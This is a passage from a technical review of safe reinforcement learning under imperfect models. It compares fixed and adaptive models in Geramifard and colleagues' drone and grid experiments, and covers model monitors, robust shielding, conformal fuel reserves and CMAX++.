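The bound is more useful for judging how accurate a model has to be. To keep the error within 5 percentage points over ten steps, η must be at most 0.005. Confirming this at 95% confidence for a model without failures takes about 600 moves in a row that all go as predicted. If the failure rate may differ from place to place, it takes about 600 moves for every combination of state and action, which is infeasible for the larger missions.

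### Updating the model during learning

The third control loop of Geramifard and colleagues replaces the fixed model with one that the system updates from experience. It keeps the knownness rule of the second loop and adds these steps after each action:

1. Update the model with the observed transition. The safety test uses the new estimate at once.
2. If the estimate now differs from the planner's copy of the model by more than a set amount, give the planner the new model and let it plan again.
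3. If the planner's policy changes, reset all knownness counts to zero, so that the learner watches the new policy before taking over again.

In the experiments the model had a single unknown number, the share of moves that go wrong, which the papers call noise. Both the fixed and the adaptive version began with an estimate of 40%, and the adaptive one gave this estimate the weight of 100 observed moves. The formula printed in both papers adds the full weight of 100 to the number of failed moves as well as to the total, so it would start at 100%. To start at 40%, it should read

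noise = (failed moves + 40) / (all moves + 100).

The planner used the noise estimate to choose between two ready-made policies rather than compute a new plan. It used the cautious policy when the estimate was above 25% and the aggressive one when it was below. With the corrected formula, the estimate falls below 25% after about 300 moves if the true noise is 20%, and after about 75 moves if it is 5%.

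Geramifard and colleagues let the planner switch policies as soon as the noise estimate crossed 25%. This worked because the true noise values were well below that threshold. If the true noise were close to 25%, the estimate could cross the threshold repeatedly, and each crossing would reset the counts and return control to the planner. Using two limits would prevent this, for example switching to the aggressive policy below 22% and back to the cautious one only above 28%.

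### The grid comparison

In the first test, an agent starts at the middle of the bottom edge of a grid called GridWorld-2 and has to reach either top corner without entering a danger zone. Wind moves it to a random free neighbouring cell 20% of the time. The agent gains 1 point for reaching a goal, loses 1 point for entering the danger zone, and loses 0.01 points for every other move. The cautious policy takes a long, safe route to the left corner, while the aggressive policy passes close to the danger zone on its way to the right corner.

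The fixed version kept its estimate of 40% and the cautious policy throughout. The adaptive version soon corrected its estimate to a weaker wind and switched policies. After 4,000 steps it performed as well as the fixed version and unfiltered SARSA did after 8,000. By 10,000 steps all three learners performed equally well and better than both of the planner's policies.

So the wrong model added time here but didn't change the final result. That was partly luck, because the optimal route stays away from the danger zone, and even a test that assumed twice the true wind probably seldom blocked it.

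### The drone comparison

The second experiment used the mission with two drones and seven places, again with a 5% chance that a move fails and burns fuel. Both filtered learners used five simulations per test and a threshold of 20%. The fixed version assumed 40% noise and used conservative CBBA, the planner that holds back fuel. The adaptive version began the same way but could switch to ordinary CBBA. The next table gives the results after 100,000 training steps, with standard errors in brackets. The learners' results come from 100 trials.

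| Method | Crash rate | Return |
|---|---|---|
| conservative planner | 0.2% | 358 |
| ordinary planner | 26% (0.4) | 452 (4) |
| SARSA alone | 84% (4) | 16 (35) |
| filtered learner, fixed model | 24% (4) | 468 (35) |
| filtered learner, adaptive model | 20% (4) | 574 (34) |

The adaptive version earned 106 points more than the fixed one, a difference of about two standard errors. Their crash rates differed by less than one standard error, so the experiment gives no evidence that an adaptive model made the drones safer.

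The comparison also doesn't show that adaptation is better than a good fixed model, because the fixed version used a noise estimate eight times too high. In the earlier experiment with the same unmodelled 5% failures, filtered SARSA used ordinary CBBA and a fixed model that included no failures. It earned 585 points with a crash rate of 18%, which is as good as the adaptive result. The gain in the table may therefore come mostly from the switch to a planner that earns more.

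As the estimate became more accurate, the system switched from a planner that crashed in 0.2% of missions to one that crashed in 26%. The new estimate was correct, but the designers chose the 25% limit, and ordinary CBBA does not account for failed moves, however accurately the system estimates their frequency.

### More reward and more crashes than the planner

The fixed-model learner earned 110 points more than its own planner but crashed about 120 times as often. Whether the extra points justify the crashes depends on the price of a drone. The experiment deducted 800 points for each failed mission. Without these penalties, the learner earns about 660 points per mission and the planner 359. The learner scores higher overall only if the penalty for a failed mission is below about 1,260 points, or 1.6 times the one used. For the adaptive learner, the limit is about 1,890 points.

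Geramifard and colleagues note that the adaptive learner's crash rate of about 20% matches the chosen threshold, ψ. This may well be a coincidence, because ψ applies to each proposal separately and does not limit the risk of a whole mission. They don't analyse what caused the crashes, so what follows is inference.

Two features of the test could explain the adaptive learner's crashes. The risks that the test permits can add up over a mission, and a test with five simulations lets many risky actions through.

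These reasons are much weaker for the fixed-model learner. On the line, the move from place 2 to place 3 that uses up the last spare fuel has an estimated risk of 61% under the assumed noise of 40%. It passes all five simulations less than 1% of the time, compared with about half the time under the true rate of 5%. The test should also have rejected most of the harmless proposals. For example, a drone that still needs four successful moves and has the planner's three units in reserve has a risk of about 0.02% in reality but 29% under the model. If both drones are in this position, all five simulations succeed only 3% of the time. A learner whose proposals are filtered this way should fly almost exactly like the conservative planner and crash about as rarely.

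I would not rely on the 24% figure until someone has explained it. Logging which component was in control when each drone lost its last spare fuel would show whether accepted proposals were responsible. Repeating the run with several hundred simulations per test would show how much the sampling contributed.

### A model of the wrong form

An adaptive model can correct only the parameters it contains. Geramifard and colleagues show this with GridWorld-3, the same grid except that the wind blows only in certain marked cells. The cells beside the danger zone are calm, so the short route past it is safe. But the model has one noise parameter for the whole grid, so after learning from the windy cells it predicts wind in the calm ones too.

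Suppose the estimate settles at 20% and the wind is equally likely to push the agent in any of four directions. A route with five cells beside the danger zone then has an estimated risk of 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, although its true risk is zero. With ψ = 0.2, an exact test blocks the route. More data only makes the average more precise, so the false alarm can be permanent. Geramifard and colleagues argued this from the example but did not test it experimentally.

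Their remedy is to execute the learner's proposals without a check in familiar states, meaning those whose knownness has passed a set limit. They conjecture that the learner then converges to the optimal policy under certain conditions. Random exploration would eventually make every state familiar, which would turn the filter off everywhere. The learner would then be running ordinary SARSA with a head start, and convergence results exist for SARSA.

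The protection ends at the same moment. Knownness counts only the planner's actions, so a high value gives no information about the action the learner now proposes. The learner may also have no useful estimate of that action. Rejected actions keep their starting values in the SARSA loop, so at place 3 with 3 units of fuel, a learner without the test would choose a fatal action on its next visit unless it explored at random. SARSA passes the penalty for a crash back one step at a time, so the operator could lose several drones before the learner chose a different action in that one state.

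Geramifard and colleagues also suggest using recorded flights to estimate the reward of the learner's policy before trusting that policy. Importance sampling does this by giving more weight to recorded flights that the learner's policy would have been likely to produce. They propose using the inaccurate model to reduce the estimate's random error. But the method needs records of the actions the policy would take, and there are none for an action that the test always rejects.

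A less drastic fix is to improve the model's form, for instance by using one noise level for the cells near the danger zone and another for the rest. Each level then needs its own data, ideally from flights that stay at a safe distance.

### Checking whether the model still fits

The system can check whether the model is still accurate instead of correcting it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) combines two checks. A controller monitor allows only actions that a formal proof has shown to be safe under the model. A model monitor compares each observed transition with the model's equations.

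One example is a car that either accelerates at a fixed rate A or coasts. If it starts at speed v and accelerates for t seconds, its new speed must be v + At and it must have travelled vt + At²/2. A car that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared from 10 metres per second should reach 12 metres per second after one second and cover 11 metres. If it reaches only 10.5 metres per second, perhaps because the road is icy, the monitor reports a violation.

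The safety proof applies as long as the model monitor finds no violation. After a violation, the learner may choose any action, because the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer the verified ones. Fulton and Platzer then reward the learner for returning to situations that the model describes, based on how far the observations are from the model's conditions. In their experiments, this reduced the number of unsafe states, though they call the results preliminary.

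For drones, letting the learner act without restriction after a violation seems the wrong response, because a model that omits a few failed moves is still good for planning the route home. The planner could fly the drones back with whatever reserve they have left, and the designer could correct the model once they land.

If the model includes chance, the monitor also has to change, because one failed move does not contradict a 5% failure rate. It can instead count failures and raise an alarm at seven or more in 50 moves. This alarm would go off about 1% of the time if the true rate is 5%, and about 90% of the time if it is 20%.

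Both kinds of monitor react only after something has gone wrong. A drone at place 3 with 3 units of fuel is already lost when its first failed move reveals the error. Monitoring therefore works best with a fuel reserve.

### Preparing for several possible models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a set of candidate models, each with its own proven safe controller. The system takes only actions that are safe under all of them and discards a model when an observation contradicts it. As the set shrinks, more actions become available. One version of the learner prefers actions that can rule out a model.

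On the line, every move might use one unit of fuel under one candidate model, while under another a headwind doubles the fuel needed for moves towards the base. With 8 units, a drone that must be safe under both models can fly no further than place 2. It can find out which model is wrong by flying to place 1 and back and checking its fuel gauge, because the trip uses 2 units without the headwind and 3 with it. If there is no headwind, the drone can fly to place 4 on its next mission.

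The guarantee holds only if the set contains a correct model and, at every step, some action is safe under every remaining candidate. A larger set is more likely to contain a correct model, but it also makes it less likely that such an action exists.

Robust models, also called interval models when they give each probability a range, extend this idea to chance. The test then uses the worst value in the range. Suppose the designer has seen 5 failures in 100 moves. At the observed rate of 5%, the move from place 2 to place 3 with 4 units has a risk of 13.6%, which would pass a test with ψ = 0.2. But the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs up to about 11%, and at that rate the risk is 27%, so the robust test rejects the move. With 50 failures in 1,000 moves, the observed rate is the same, but the interval ends at about 6.5%. The worst-case risk is then 17%, and the move passes.

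Geramifard and colleagues criticised the robust methods of their time for ignoring data gathered during operation and for often being too cautious. Newer work addresses the first problem. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* derives its ranges from data, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recomputes its shield as episodes accumulate. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies learned robust models to monitors. Robust methods are still often too cautious where data are scarce, as in the Pac-Man example, where no shield could meet the requirement. A single range for the whole grid would not help in GridWorld-3, because it would treat calm and windy cells alike.

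The designer can also calibrate the safety margin without changing the model. Suppose the log holds 99 flights of the same kind. For each one, the designer calculates how much more fuel the drone used than the model predicted, then takes the 95th smallest of these numbers as the reserve. The probability that the next flight needs more than this reserve is at most 5%. This is a simple case of conformal prediction, and the guarantee holds however wrong the model is. For trips to place 3 and back with 5% failures, the reserve would usually be one unit.

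The guarantee depends on the next flight resembling the recorded ones. A learner changes its routes as it improves, so the designer has to repeat the calibration. A reserve measured on short flights may also be too small for long ones.

### Planning around wrong predictions

In *Cmax++*, Vemula, Bagnell and Likhachev (2020) kept the planning model fixed even after the robot found errors in it. Their reason is that engineers often use a lot of computation to build such models in advance, and a robot cannot redo this work while it is moving.

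In CMAX++, the robot keeps a list of every state-action pair for which the model predicted the wrong result. An earlier method, CMAX, gives these pairs a very high cost so that the planner avoids them. CMAX++ instead learns their true cost from experience and uses it in the plan, relying on the model for all other pairs.

The difference between CMAX and CMAX++ matters when the robot can't avoid the model's errors. In one simulation, a robot had to drive 200 laps on each of 10 tracks with icy patches that the model left out. CMAX finished on 2 tracks and got stuck on the ice on the other 8, while CMAX++ finished on all 10. In another, a robot arm had to lift an object 20 times in a row that was heavier than the model assumed. CMAX managed this in one of five set-ups and CMAX++ in all five. Two methods that learned corrections to the model needed an average of 41 and 56 steps for the first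 attempt, compared with 17 for CMAX++.

These results don't carry over to drones that can run out of fuel. Vemula and colleagues assume that the robot can reach its goal from every state, so it can recover from any mistake. Their guarantee for CMAX++ also requires any model errors to be optimistic, so that the model never makes a good route look worse than it is. The robot then rules out bad routes by trying them. A safety test has to err toward pessimism, because some bad routes destroy the drone on the first attempt.

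Their method also assumes deterministic moves. If moves failed at random 5% of the time, a list of wrong predictions would fill up quickly, since 59 attempts at the same move give a 95% chance of at least one failure. iCCA could still use such a list for lasting errors, such as a link between two places that always costs two units instead of one. The test would use the observed cost for that link and the fixed model everywhere else.

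### When to keep the model fixed

A fixed model is the better choice when its errors are on the safe side and reduce reward only slightly, or when a modest reserve covers them. It is also better when engineers have verified the planner or computed a shield in advance, because they would have to repeat that work after every update. An update based on little data can do harm, because a lucky series of flights makes the environment look safer than it is.

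Adaptation makes most sense for a quantity that changes over time, is the same in all states and can be measured on safe flights, such as the energy a drone uses per move as its battery ages. It makes least sense for dangers that differ from place to place, because the drones gather data only where the test already lets them fly.

The designer can also keep the model fixed during each mission and revise it between missions. A reasonable rule is to apply a revision before the next flight if it raises the estimated risks, but only after a review if it lowers them, because accepting a dangerous action can destroy a drone, while rejecting a safe one usually only reduces reward. After a revision that lowers the estimated risks, the designer should also remove the penalties that the learner received for rejections under the old model. Otherwise, with a penalty of 100, the learner would keep avoiding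 actions that the test now accepts.
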